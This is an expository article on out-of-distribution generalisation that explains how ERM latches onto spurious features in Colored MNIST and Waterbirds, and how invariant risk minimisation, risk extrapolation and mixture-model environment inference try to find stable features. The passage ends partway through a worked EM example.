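# Jointly learning sub-populations and invariant features for out-of-distribution generalisation

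## What goes wrong when data from different sub-populations are pooled?

Machine learning models learn from examples, each pairing an input (such as a photograph) with a label (such as the name of the animal in it). The usual training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to minimise its average loss over all the training examples. ERM works well when the model later meets data from the same sources in the same proportions. But large datasets tend to combine data from different hospitals, countries or years, and the mix often changes after training. A pattern that predicted the label in the old mix can then stop predicting it, or start predicting the opposite. Out-of-distribution generalisation means predicting well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Some methods try to achieve this by estimating which hidden sub-populations make up the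 training data and keeping only the patterns that hold in all of them.

### Colour and shape in Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the failure with Colored MNIST, a small artificial task built from MNIST's grayscale images of handwritten digits. The paper gives the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flips a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape correctly indicates its label only 75% of the time. It then colours every image red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% at test.

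Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) ran ERM on the two training environments together in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. The model classified 86.3% of the training images correctly but only 13.8% of the test images, where random guessing would get 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues got similar results in the original run, with 87.4% and 17.1%. They also trained a model on grayscale versions of the images, and it reached 73.0% at test, so the digits themselves were not too hard to learn.

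ERM relies on colour because colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data and shape only 75%. Shape is right and colour wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.15, about 0.11, while colour is right and shape wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.85, about 0.21. Colour is therefore right in roughly 65% of the cases where the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier for the pooled data always follows colour, and ERM is designed to find that classifier. More data of the same kind would not help, nor would training on just one of the two environments, since colour is the better predictor in each. Creager and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the share of flipped labels. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape becomes the better predictor, and ERM then performs well at test.

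The training data contain a clue that colour is unreliable. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Pooling the environments hides the variation in colour's agreement, leaving only its average of 85%.

### Birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds

The second standard example is Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on each background.

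In the run by Creager and colleagues, ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.3% worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. The average stays high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

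Waterbirds fails for a different reason from Colored MNIST, where colour is the better predictor in the training data. In Waterbirds the bird determines the label and the background agrees with it only 95% of the time, so a learner with unlimited data should learn to rely on the bird. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Arjovsky, 2019), makes this point about a similar case, a classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them. But the data are finite and the network is large, so it can sort most of the images by background, which is easy to learn, and memorise the few exceptions. The results from Sagawa and colleagues fit this account well. Their fully trained ERM model classified every training image correctly, including the 56 awkward ones, but got only 60.0% of the worst group right at test. When they stopped after a single pass through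 the data, which left little chance to memorise anything, average test accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

Even when ERM does badly on minority groups, the network's pretrained features can stay informative. *HSFM* (2026), a method for repairing classifiers with this problem, builds on earlier observations of this and so treats the feature extractor and the small prediction head on top of it as separate parts.

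These early ERM figures come from a ResNet-50, an image network that is no longer a leading model but that researchers still use for comparison. Later runs score higher. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) reports 66.4% on the worst group, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 70.8%. The baseline has drifted by ten points since the early figures, which matters when judging a new method's reported gain over ERM.

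Newer models also show this weakness. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from large collections of captioned images and can classify pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP scored 51.3% on the worst group and SigLIP 2 scored 50.9%. Their averages were 74.5% and 72.4%, so some of the shortfall may be because they find the whole task difficult. But Zaazou and Thomas also found that both models encode a scene as roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, so the background remains strongly present for any classifier to use.

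If every training image has a group label, Group DRO offers a direct remedy by minimising the loss of the worst-performing known group instead of the average loss. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to between 84.6% and 91.4%, depending on the tuning, when regularisation was strong enough to keep the network from memorising the training set.

### The terms and the goal

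A *sub-population* is a part of the data, possibly hidden, with its own relationship between features and label. An *environment* is a sub-population as it appears to the learner, that is, a group of examples with the same known or inferred group label. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives distinct sites, experimental regimes and time periods as typical environments.

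A *stable* (or invariant) *feature* is one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. If $\Phi(X)$ is the feature computed from the input $X$, this means that the conditional distribution $P^e(Y \mid \Phi(X))$ of the label $Y$ does not depend on the environment $e$. A *spurious feature* is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. In Colored MNIST, digit shape is stable and colour is spurious. A stable feature can still be the weaker predictor in training, as digit shape is here.

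The four groups of Waterbirds are combinations of label and background, so all the images in a group share one label, and there is no relation between features and label to learn within a group. An environment normally contains both labels, but many papers use "group" and "environment" interchangeably.

Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. ERM minimises the average risk over the training data. The out-of-distribution goal is

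$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment the model might meet, including those absent from training.

An example from Arjovsky shows how much the two goals can differ. Let $X_1$ be standard Gaussian noise, let $Y = X_1 + N$, and let $X_2 = \beta Y + N'$, where $N$ and $N'$ are independent standard Gaussian noise. The coefficient $\beta$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and can take any value in later environments. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 whatever $\beta$ is. In the environment with $\beta = 10$, the best linear rule is $(X_1 + 10X_2)/101$, with an error of about 0.01. In an environment with $\beta = -200$, the same rule has an error of about 865. Since $\beta$ is unbounded, a linear predictor has finite worst-case risk only if it uses $X_1$ alone.

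One very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, making two predictors look equally good even if they differ in every other environment. Arjovsky acknowledges this but keeps the definition because it is simple. He also states that no method can generalise if the test data may be unrelated to the training data, so every method has to assume something about how $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ relates to the training environments.

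### Why the group labels are missing or wrong

Comparing environments requires knowing which environment each example came from, and datasets often lack that information. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the habit of merging data from many sources without recording the source. Sometimes people remove the information on purpose. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this shuffling discards the evidence of what is stable from one writer to the next.

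Adding labels afterwards is expensive, and privacy rules can forbid it. It can also be unclear what to label. A medical archive may record the scanner, department and hospital for every image without indicating which of these should define the environments. CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays that *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses as a test case, has no specified spurious attribute. Pezeshki and colleagues recall that some chest X-ray classifiers from the COVID-19 pandemic relied on the patient's age or position. They add that human annotators may be unable to see the patterns that mislead a network. Even the number of environments can be unknown, and *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) addresses this case for models of physical systems.

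Even when data come with environment labels, those labels can be too coarse to expose a spurious feature. Liu and colleagues imagine photographs of cats and dogs, taken on grass or in water and signed by one of two photographers, Irma and Eric. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. Irma signs 90% of the cat pictures in the first environment, and Eric signs 90% of them in the second. Comparing the environments reveals that the signature is spurious, because its relation to the label reverses. The background is also spurious, but it appears stable because its relation to the label is the same in both environments. Exposing it would require a finer division that separates cats in water from cats on grass.

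### Inferring the environments first

The response has two stages. A *frontend* divides the pooled data into inferred environments, and a *backend* learns stable features from those environments. In Waterbirds, a useful frontend would put images whose bird and background match in one environment and mismatched images in another. The background then predicts the correct label in the first environment and the wrong label in the second, while the bird's appearance predicts the correct label in both.

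Splitting a dataset into random halves doesn't help find invariant features, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable produces differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this can destroy the invariance the backend is meant to find. For instance, splitting the Colored MNIST images by whether *shape* agrees with the label would make shape look spurious.

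The simplest approach runs the stages once, in sequence. The frontend divides the data, often using the mistakes of a first, biased model, and the backend trains on that division. Liu and colleagues instead run the stages in a loop, because finding good environments requires some idea of which features are spurious, and finding those features requires good environments. The frontend uses the backend's current estimate of the spurious features to divide the data again, and they argue that each stage improves the other. Creager and colleagues tried training both parts together with alternating updates, but saw no empirical benefit and kept the sequence. One difficulty they name is that the environments keep changing during training, which makes it hard to ensure that the final model is invariant across all of them.

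### From causal inference to environment inference

The underlying idea comes from statistics. In a causal model, the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any other part of the system. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this known property in reverse. It searches for sets of predictors whose relation to the target does not change across experimental settings, and treats them as candidates for the direct causes. The method needs data already sorted by setting, and it chooses among measured variables, which suits gene activity much better than pixels.

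Invariant risk minimisation (IRM; Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to learned representations by seeking one on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment, but it still needed environment labels. Environment inference (Creager and colleagues, 2020) and heterogeneous risk minimisation (Liu and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. The first infers the environments and then learns the invariant features, while the second alternates between the two steps. Research on known environments has also continued. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), for example, still uses a baseline regression that pools the data and ignores which environment each observation came from.

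## If the sub-populations were known, how would a model find the stable features?

If every training example had a correct environment label, the backend could fit the same regression in each environment and look for coefficients that stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues give a variant of the earlier example with a stable variable $X_1$ and a spurious variable $X_2$. The label is again $Y = X_1 + N$, but $X_2$ is now $Y + N'$ in every environment, and the environments differ in $\sigma^2$, the variance of both $X_1$ and $N$. $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the variance of $N'$ is 1 in both.

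Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing on $X_2$ gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, and in a regression on both variables the coefficient of $X_1$ falls from 0.091 to 0.048. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone is stable, but it predicts far worse, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, compared with less than 1 in both for $X_2$. A method that picks $X_1$ therefore has to give up most of its training accuracy to avoid a coefficient that changes by 0.024.

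Group DRO would not make that sacrifice. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that minimising the worst training risk leads to a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks. Here, minimising any such average favours a model that uses $X_2$.

### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) makes stability a constraint. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which computes the prediction from those features:

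$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint means that retraining the classifier on any single environment, with $\Phi$ fixed, would not reduce the loss in that environment. With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the average label for each feature value $h$. The constraint therefore holds when $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ is the same in every environment, for all values $h$ that occur in all of them. This is a little weaker than the definition of a stable feature, which requires the whole distribution of the label to match. In the regression example, $X_1$ meets only the weaker condition because the noise in $Y$ differs between environments.

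A representation that discards everything can also satisfy the constraint, as long as the average label is the same in every sub-population. The objective includes the sum of risks to exclude such useless solutions.

### IRMv1, the practical version

The constrained problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty, and it took them a few steps to find one that works.

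To measure how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment, the size of the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ works better than the distance between $w$ and the environment's best classifier. Suppose $\Phi$ multiplies $X_2$ by a small number $c$, and the solution lies at $c = 0$. The best classifier compensates with a weight proportional to $1/c$, so the distance grows as $c$ shrinks and then drops abruptly at $c = 0$. Gradient-based training cannot reach the solution by minimising this distance. The size of the gradient is zero when $w$ is optimal, and it varies smoothly with $c$.

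That still leaves a loophole. Dividing $\Phi$ by a large number and multiplying $w$ by the same number changes no prediction, yet it shrinks the penalty towards zero. The final version, IRMv1, closes the loophole by fixing $w$ at the number 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and its output is the prediction itself (in classification, the score before conversion to a probability). The "dummy" classifier $w$ multiplies that output by 1, which leaves it unchanged, and is included only to provide a derivative. The gradient $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the risk in environment $e$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the risk.

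With squared error the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$. In the regression example this is zero in both environments for $\Phi = X_1$. For $\Phi = aX_2$ with nonzero $a$, it is zero only at $a = 0.952$ in one environment and $a = 0.976$ in the other, so every nonzero multiple of $X_2$ is penalised. The penalty is small, though. At the compromise $a = 0.968$, it totals about 0.77 over the two environments, while the total risk is about 28 lower than for $X_1$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 37 before $X_1$ achieves the lower objective.

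On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 classified 66.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 17.1% for ERM. A predictor that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. IRMv1's training accuracy fell to 70.8%, as expected when a model stops using colour. These are 2019 results from a small network on an artificial task.

Liu and colleagues later gave IRM the true environment labels in a simulation with three training environments and seven test environments of increasing difficulty. With nine stable variables and one spurious one, ERM's error rose from 0.290 in the first training environment to 0.689 in the last test environment, while IRM's rose from 0.306 to 0.392. With five stable and five spurious variables, ERM's error rose from 0.238 to 0.980 and IRM's from 0.287 to 0.504. IRM reduced reliance on the spurious variables but did not eliminate it.

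### Equal risks

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the risks themselves. Their starting point is Group DRO, which minimises the worst risk over all mixtures of the training environments. They extend the mixtures to include negative weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \; \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(\theta).$$

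Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives Group DRO, and a negative $\lambda_{\min}$ extrapolates beyond the environments in the data.

Colored MNIST illustrates the effect, with the error rate as the risk. A classifier that follows colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while one that follows shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. Colour has the lower average risk (15% against 25%) and the lower worst-case risk (20% against 25%), so both ERM and Group DRO choose it. With $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, the weights can be 2 and −1. The weighted risk is then $2 \times 20 - 10 = 30\%$ for colour and still 25% for shape, so shape now has the lower risk. Those weights correspond to an imaginary environment where colour agrees with the label only 70% of the time. Weights of 8 and −7 would correspond to the actual test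 environment, where it agrees 10% of the time.

As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the criterion forces the training risks to be equal. The usual practical form penalises their variance instead:

$$\sum_e R^e(\theta) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of environments. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) attributes this choice to a smoother optimisation landscape. The penalty can increase the risk in the easiest environment, which looks perverse but is necessary whenever that environment is easy because of a spurious feature.

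Equal risks are the wrong target when some environments are noisier than others. In the regression example, the correct predictor has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so it incurs a variance penalty. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that IRM does better in such cases. Risk extrapolation does better when the frequency of the inputs changes but their relation to the label does not. In that case IRM's constraint does not usefully narrow the choice of predictor, while equalising the risks still pushes a model of limited capacity to fit rare inputs.

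### Equal gradients and learned gates

The backend of heterogeneous risk minimisation uses a third quantity, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's own parameters. Liu and colleagues take this penalty from work by Koyama and Yamaguchi in 2020. If $\mathcal{L}^e(\theta)$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathcal{L}^e(\theta)\big] + \lambda \, \operatorname{trace}\big(\operatorname{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^e(\theta))\big).$$

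For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss in environment $e$ changes as that parameter changes. The trace adds up the variances of these rates across environments. It is zero when each parameter's rate is the same in every environment.

In the regression example, a model with weight 1 on $X_1$ and weight 0 on $X_2$ makes exactly the right predictions but still incurs this penalty. The gradient for the weight of $X_2$ is −20 in one environment and −40 in the other, because using $X_2$ would reduce the loss in both, by different amounts. If the model has no access to $X_2$, the penalty is zero. It therefore helps to remove an input completely, as the gates do.

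Liu and colleagues multiply each input variable $x_i$ by a gate $m_i$ between 0 and 1. They start from a mask of zeros and ones, but training with such hard choices has high variance, so they make each gate a random number that training can shift gradually:

$$m_i = \max\{0, \min\{1, \mu_i + \epsilon\}\}, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Training adjusts $\mu_i$. The gate is open at all with probability $\text{CDF}(\mu_i/\sigma)$, where CDF is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. That is 50% when $\mu_i = 0$, about 98% when $\mu_i = 2\sigma$ and about 2% when $\mu_i = -2\sigma$. The loss in each environment becomes

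$$\mathcal{L}^e(\theta, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M \odot X^e, Y^e; \theta)\big] + \alpha \sum_i \text{CDF}(\mu_i/\sigma),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $M$ is the vector of gates and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The last term is the expected number of open gates, and $\alpha$ is the cost of each one. A variable therefore keeps its gate open only if it reduces the loss by enough to cover $\alpha$ and whatever it adds to the gradient penalty. For linear models Liu and colleagues multiply the gradient variances by the gates, so a closed gate removes its variable from the penalty too.

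The gated input $M \odot X$ estimates the stable features, and the remainder $(1 - M) \odot X$ estimates the spurious ones. This works for tables whose columns are each either stable or spurious, but not for images, because a single pixel is neither.

### Why a few environments leave too many features looking stable

All these methods can only detect changes that occur between the training environments. Liu and colleagues make this precise with the *invariance set*, which contains every feature (or combination of features) that looks stable across a given collection of environments $\mathcal{E}$:

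$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}} = \{\Phi(X) : Y \perp \mathcal{E} \mid \Phi(X)\}.$$

Under this condition, once $\Phi(X)$ is known, the example's environment adds no information about its label. The *maximal invariant predictor* is the member of this set with the highest mutual information with the label. Liu and colleagues prove that predicting from the maximal invariant predictor of *all* possible environments solves the worst-case problem. They assume that the stable features determine the label up to independent noise and that the relation between everything else and the label can change arbitrarily.

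A learner has only the training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. Each environment adds a condition that a feature must meet to count as invariant, so having fewer environments can leave more features in the set: $\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}$. Choosing the most informative feature in this larger set then tends to favour spurious features, since any that remain are likely to be informative in training.

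The signed photographs of cats and dogs described earlier are a numerical example of this. Liu and colleagues mix four pure environments to make the two training environments. Environment 5 is 90% environment 1 and 10% environment 2, and environment 6 is 90% environment 3 and 10% environment 4. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the proportions are as follows.

| Environment | Water pictures that show a cat | Irma's pictures that show a cat |
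|---|---|---|
| 5 (mixture of 1 and 2) | 90% | 90% |
| 6 (mixture of 3 and 4) | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

Environments 5 and 6 expose only the signature. Splitting the mixtures into environments 1 to 4 exposes the background too.

Environments 1 and 2 would be enough on their own, since both columns go from 100% to 0%. Environments 1 and 3 would not be, because water predicts "cat" in both. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a new environment does not shrink the invariance set if the current maximal invariant predictor relates to the label there as it did before.

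The toy example assumes that the animal determines the label completely, so a model that recognises animals perfectly gains nothing by adding the background. A real classifier sometimes misjudges the animal, so it may also rely on a background that looks stable.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* has a numerical example in which adding a third environment rules out $x_2$, a feature that falsely appears stable in the first two. In all three environments, the label is $y = x_1 + 0.5$ plus noise. The average of $x_1$ is 0 in the first environment, 2 in the second and 5 in the third. In the first two, $x_2 = y + 0.1$ plus noise. In the third, $x_2 = x_1 + y + 0.1$ plus noise. All the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

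In the first two environments, the best prediction from both variables follows the same rule, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.2$. Its error variance is half that of the rule that uses $x_1$ alone. So the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is in the invariance set for these environments and is more informative than $x_1$. In a typical example from the third environment, $x_1$ is 5, $x_2$ is 10.6 and $y$ is 5.5. The rule using both variables predicts 8.0, an error of 2.5, while the rule using $x_1$ alone is typically wrong by about 0.1.

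The method in that work computes a probability for each candidate set of stable features. With 200 examples per environment, it split the probability between $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ when it had two environments, and concentrated it on $\{x_1\}$ when it had three. The average of $x_1$ changed from 0 in the first environment to 2 in the second, but that difference gave no evidence about whether $x_2$ was stable.

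The false feature in this example is an effect of the label. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* describes the same problem in biology, where a measurement affected by the outcome can look stable without helping to produce it. Its method allows each variable only one of two roles. Either the variable helps to produce the label, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or it is affected by the label, with a separate coefficient in each environment.

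### When the penalty is satisfied and the predictor is still wrong

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, IRM finds a truly invariant predictor if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 50 features, that means more than 52 environments. They call the result pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

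Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification model with Gaussian features. The label shifts the average of some features by the same amount in every environment, and shifts the average of $d_e$ others, the spurious features, by an amount that depends on the environment. Even with unlimited data, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, there is a predictor that uses only spurious features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant one. The researchers expect real data to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

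Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear result is more damaging to IRM. They construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on inputs resembling the training data, and like ERM's solution elsewhere. Because the penalty depends only on training data, this predictor nearly satisfies it. If a test environment is different enough, nearly all its inputs fall in the region where the predictor relies on spurious features. If those features have also reversed their relation to the label, accuracy is close to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved nothing for non-linear representations and left open whether some non-invariant predictors might score well on both parts of their objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that some do, and extended their results to risk extrapolation and similar methods.

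IRMv1 has a further problem of its own. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that its practical constraint differs greatly from the original one, so IRMv1 can miss an obvious invariance and do worse than ERM on new environments. To see how this can happen, suppose the label is +1 or −1. Clue A agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, and clue B agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

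The best invariant predictor outputs 0.8 with the sign of A, and its squared error is 0.36 in every environment. Now consider a predictor that also takes its sign from A but outputs 0.956 when the clues agree and 0.294 when they disagree. It plainly uses B. The average label for a given output also differs between the environments, so the original IRM constraint would exclude it. But its IRMv1 gradient is zero (up to rounding) in both environments, and its squared errors there are 0.30 and 0.33, so IRMv1 ranks it above the invariant predictor for every value of $\lambda$. If B later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the error rises to 0.76. ERM's error would be 0.61. (Yes-or-no decisions would survive in this example, since the sign always follows A. The damage is to the confidence of the predictions.)

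The argument for the gradient-variance penalty has a related gap. Liu and colleagues prove that the maximal invariant predictor minimises their objective. Their proof uses the fact that invariance makes the penalty zero, but they do not show that a zero penalty implies invariance.

Large networks can also keep all these penalties low by memorising the training data. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, as the ERM model did on Waterbirds, its risks and gradients are close to zero in all environments, whatever features it uses. The penalties therefore have an effect only while the model is still making mistakes.

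Experiments fit these results. In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four proposers, published the DomainBed benchmark, in which no invariant learning method consistently beat ERM. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, still describe the evidence as mixed, and ask whether the data could be partly responsible, along with the algorithms.

### Different environments are worth more than many environments

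Zhou and colleagues study a linear model with Gaussian data, $d$ input dimensions and $k$ stable ones. They measure diversity by a separation $\gamma$, which is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of any spurious feature, for the same values of the stable features. If the environments differ only in how strongly the spurious features follow the label, the number of examples needed *per environment* is proportional to

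$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Well below this size no estimator is reliably accurate, and well above it the error falls steadily. Halving the separation quadruples the requirement. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement for each one, which leaves the total unchanged. When the relation between spurious features and label does not vary at all, no amount of data is enough.

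The number of environments still matters, because the formula requires every spurious direction to vary between some pair of environments, and that takes at least $d - k + 1$ of them. Since $d - k$ is the number of spurious dimensions, this is the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Above it, the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. With fewer environments, recovery may still be possible, but only if the spurious features vary in some simpler, structured way.

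In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The two comparisons start from different baselines, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence of which matters more. The default set-up has 16 spurious dimensions and only four environments, whereas the guarantee requires 17 environments. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* supports the same conclusion with a different method. Its probabilities settle on the true stable features at a rate that depends on the product of the number of examples, the number of environments and a measure of how much the environments differ.

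The evidence from images is weaker. On Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues report that IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% with "low diversity" to 86% with "high diversity". But their low-diversity data have a strong spurious bias common to all environments, which their high-diversity data lack. ERM improved even more, from 68% to 84%, because the shortcut had become less useful. Their Colored MNIST experiment varies the difference between environments more directly, and worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ERM.

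Even with diverse environments and enough data, finding the stable features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single stable direction hidden among many inputs. Two environments and a moderate number of examples are enough to identify it by searching through all the candidates, but the search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They prove that any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve a sparse recovery problem that they assume has no fast solution. The assumption is plausible because the sparse recovery problem resembles the planted clique problem (finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network), which many researchers believe is hard. But Zhou and colleagues do not derive one from the other, and their result concerns the worst case. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* cites a 2025 proof by Gu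 and colleagues that finding exact invariance is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

On simulated problems designed to contain many near-stable decoys, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Other problems are much easier. For instance, if the stable and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, a fast algorithm can test the features one at a time.

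## How can a mixture model find sub-populations nobody has labelled?

When nobody has recorded the environments, the frontend has to estimate them from the pooled data. Heterogeneous risk minimisation does this with a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of several sources. The model estimates what each source looks like and which source each example probably came from.

Most clustering methods group examples with similar features. On Waterbirds, they could sort the photographs by brightness, and the background might then predict the label equally well in bright and dark images. A new environment helps only if the spurious features relate to the label differently there, so Liu and colleagues cluster the examples by that relation.

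### A regression for every cluster

Let $\psi_i$ be the suspected spurious features of example $i$, and $y_i$ its label. In the first round, $\psi_i$ contains every input variable because there is no estimate yet of which features are spurious. Later rounds use the backend's estimate. The user chooses the number of clusters, $K$.

The centre of cluster $j$ is a predictor $f_{\Theta_j}$, for example a linear regression with its own coefficients $\Theta_j$. Labels scatter around its predictions with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, so the density of label $y$ in cluster $j$ is

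$$h_j(\psi, y) = \frac{e^{-d_j^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \text{where } d_j = y - f_{\Theta_j}(\psi) \text{ is the prediction error.}$$

Each cluster also has a weight $q_j$, its share of the data, and the weights add up to 1. The frontend chooses the centres and weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, h_j(\psi_i, y_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. This is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. An example adds little to it if at least one cluster of reasonable weight predicts its label well.

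The formula contains no probability for the features, so two images with very different backgrounds can share a cluster if the same rule predicts both labels. Images with identical features can also fall into different clusters if their labels differ. Statisticians call this kind of model a finite mixture of regressions.

Fitting it is circular, because the best centres depend on which examples belong to each cluster, and the memberships depend on the centres. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

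1. **Expectation.** With the centres and weights fixed, compute the probability that each example belongs to each cluster:
$$r_{ij} = \frac{q_j\, h_j(\psi_i, y_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, h_k(\psi_i, y_i)}.$$
2. **Maximisation.** With these probabilities fixed, set each weight $q_j$ to the average of $r_{ij}$ over all examples, and refit each centre by minimising $\sum_i r_{ij}\,(y_i - f_{\Theta_j}(\psi_i))^2$. This is an ordinary regression in which an example counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the cluster.

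Neither step can lower the likelihood if the regressions reach their minimum. When the values stop changing, the frontend assigns example $i$ to environment $j$ with probability $r_{ij}$.

Computing $r_{ij}$ requires the label, so the formula cannot assign a new, unlabelled example to a cluster. That doesn't matter here, because the backend trains one predictor for all environments and uses the clusters only during training.

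### A worked example with two lines

Suppose there is one feature $x$ and two clusters, centred on $y = x$ and $y = -x$. The noise is $\sigma = 0.5$, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

Take the point $(1, -0.9)$. It misses the line $y = x$ by 1.9 and the line $y = -x$ by 0.1. Dividing the squared misses by $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$ gives 7.22 and 0.02, and the exponentials of minus these numbers are 0.0007 and 0.980. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.0007 and 0.098, so the point belongs to $y = -x$ with a probability of about 0.993. The same calculation for other points gives:

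| Point $(x, y)$ | Probability of $y = x$ | Probability of $y = -x$ |
|---|---|---|
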